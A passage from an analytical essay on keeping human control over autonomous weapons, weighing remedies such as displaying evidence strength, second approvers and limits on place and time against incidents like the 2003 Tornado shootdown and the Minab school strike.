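The display could avoid this by showing the strength of the evidence. The system labels 95% of hostile tracks and 5% of harmless ones, so a hostile track is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to be labelled. This ratio is the same on a quiet day and during an attack. But the operator then has to combine it with an estimate of how many tracks are hostile, which most people would find hard even when not under attack. A practical display might show the combined result for both an ordinary day and an attack, along with the evidence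 behind it.

The Navy's experiments support showing officers the evidence, because it helped them recognise threats. The F-16 experiment gives reason for caution about confidence scores, because wrong scores led to more mistakes even though people noticed the problem. ARI points out that a system used in conditions it wasn't trained for can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that an enemy may deliberately cause this.

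It may be easier to show operators whether the equipment is working. The directive already requires clear feedback on the system's status. On Gettysburg, a prominent warning that IFF replies were not appearing could have mattered more than any probability. Such a warning has to be rare enough that people still read it, and the alerts about old data before Minab may have been too frequent for that.

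### A second approver

Suppose one person catches 80% of wrong labels. Adding a second person who is equally good and checks independently cuts the miss rate from 20% to 4%. But if both look at the same screen and believe the same faulty IFF, the second may catch almost nothing the first missed, leaving the miss rate near 20%.

Even independent checks make a crew more likely to hold fire on real attackers. If each of two people wrongly rejects 5% of real attackers and either can stop the shot, the crew will hold fire on nearly 10% of them. That rate might be acceptable before a planned strike, but much less so for a ship under missile attack.

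Crews have often had a second person with better information. The captain of USS Sides correctly judged that the Iranian airliner was no threat, and people elsewhere in Gettysburg's strike group reportedly recognised the jet, but neither judgment changed the decision to fire. The extra step that commanders added after the Tornado was shot down failed because the person taking it misunderstood what his order would do. A second approver therefore needs a separate source of information, clear authority to stop the attack and practice in using that authority. Without these, each approver may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

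### Limits on place and time

A commander can also make mistakes less likely by restricting where the weapon searches and for how long. Suppose 40 harmless vehicles cross an area each hour, and a group of autonomous munitions would wrongly attack 5% of them. In two hours, the munitions would make four wrongful attacks on average. If the commander limits the search to 30 minutes and to half the area, with half the traffic, the average falls to 0.5.

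This restriction works even if the operator is exhausted or the radio link fails. However, if enemy vehicles are spread evenly across the area, the weapon also finds only an eighth as many of them. The restriction improves the ratio of right to wrong attacks only if the commander picks a place and time with relatively more enemies or fewer civilians.

Patriot's history supports this remedy, since an automatic mode designed for the edge of space became dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Red Cross favours a version of the same idea. According to Anews, it wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

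Geographic limits work only if planners have accurate information about the area. At Minab, the planners had a boundary on a map, but their information about what was inside it was old. A boundary also does not protect a school bus that enters the area after launch. A warship's crew cannot control where airliners fly, but they can choose when to leave automatic mode on.

### The remedies applied to past mistakes

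The table gives a rough judgment of whether each remedy would have prevented four of the mistakes already described.

| Remedy | Tornado, 2003 | F-18, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | Likely; testers knew of the fault | Possibly, if it covered launcher settings | Likely, if it covered lost IFF replies | Possibly, if it covered outdated entries |
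| Certifying the weapon | Possibly | Less likely; the ghost track was hard to foresee | Possibly; the IFF was faulty | Unlikely; the error was in the data |
| Five-second minimum | No; probably exempt | No; probably exempt | No; the captain chose to fire | No; planners had longer |
| Fewer targets per person | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Showing uncertainty | Possibly | Possibly | Likely, if it showed the IFF fault | Only if commanders acted on it |
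| Second approver | Possibly, with separate information | Unlikely; headquarters gave the order | Only if able to interrupt | Only with recent images |
| Limits on place and time | Possibly, with safer aircraft routes | Unlikely during a missile threat | Possibly, near the carrier | Only if planners knew of the school |

These judgments were made with hindsight, and the table includes only wrongful attacks. A crew trained to wait before firing at something like the Tornado might also wait before firing at a real missile.

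### Whether people can supervise at machine speed

Some researchers and officials believe that good training and design can make human supervision effective. They can cite the Navy's improved display, the cadets who rejected most wrong advice, and the finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Opponents can reply that no army has yet shown that a crew can reliably catch a weapon's rare mistakes after months of quiet watches. Hawley doubts that people can do this, though the Army never tried the training he recommended. Even so, a government that relies on supervision should have to show that it works before fielding the weapon.

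Others, including Just Security and to some extent Sharkey, put more weight on control before activation, when people have time to think. This avoids asking an operator to do something impossible, but people who have time may not use it. The commanders at Minab chose when to start the war and still approved a school as a target, and planners can trust a database as uncritically as a crew trusts a label. People also learn things after launch that no planner could have known. If a weapon flies for an hour and a radio link is available, giving up the ability to call it back seems hard to justify.

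Campaigners for a ban argue that if neither kind of control is dependable, governments should not field the weapons at all. Opponents usually object that a broad ban would take away ships' defences against missiles. The Red Cross's narrower proposal largely avoids this problem, because a gun that shoots down missiles does not directly target people. A more difficult objection is that a ban would leave decision-support systems in use, and an officer who approves every name on a list may exercise no more control than one who activates an autonomous weapon. The ban's supporters can fairly answer that a person who must approve each attack can at least refuse, and that a treaty could be worth having even if it left some problems unsolved. Opposition from the United States and Russia is a serious obstacle to a treaty, though it does not show that the argument for one is wrong.

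Defenders of automatic fire argue that requiring human approval can lead to deaths, and in some cases they are right. If 30 missiles arrive in a minute and a crew can judge only three, requiring approval for each shot leaves 27 unopposed. The Air Force's order that Patriot crews get permission before firing carried the same risk. Not every weapon needs to fire without approval, however. ARI quotes an earlier argument by Scharre that in many uses a person could still authorise targets with little delay, because the weapon can steer itself. The need for speed is a good reason to let a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles in clear airspace, but a much weaker one when the side using the weapon chose the time of the attack, or when friendly aircraft are coming in to land.
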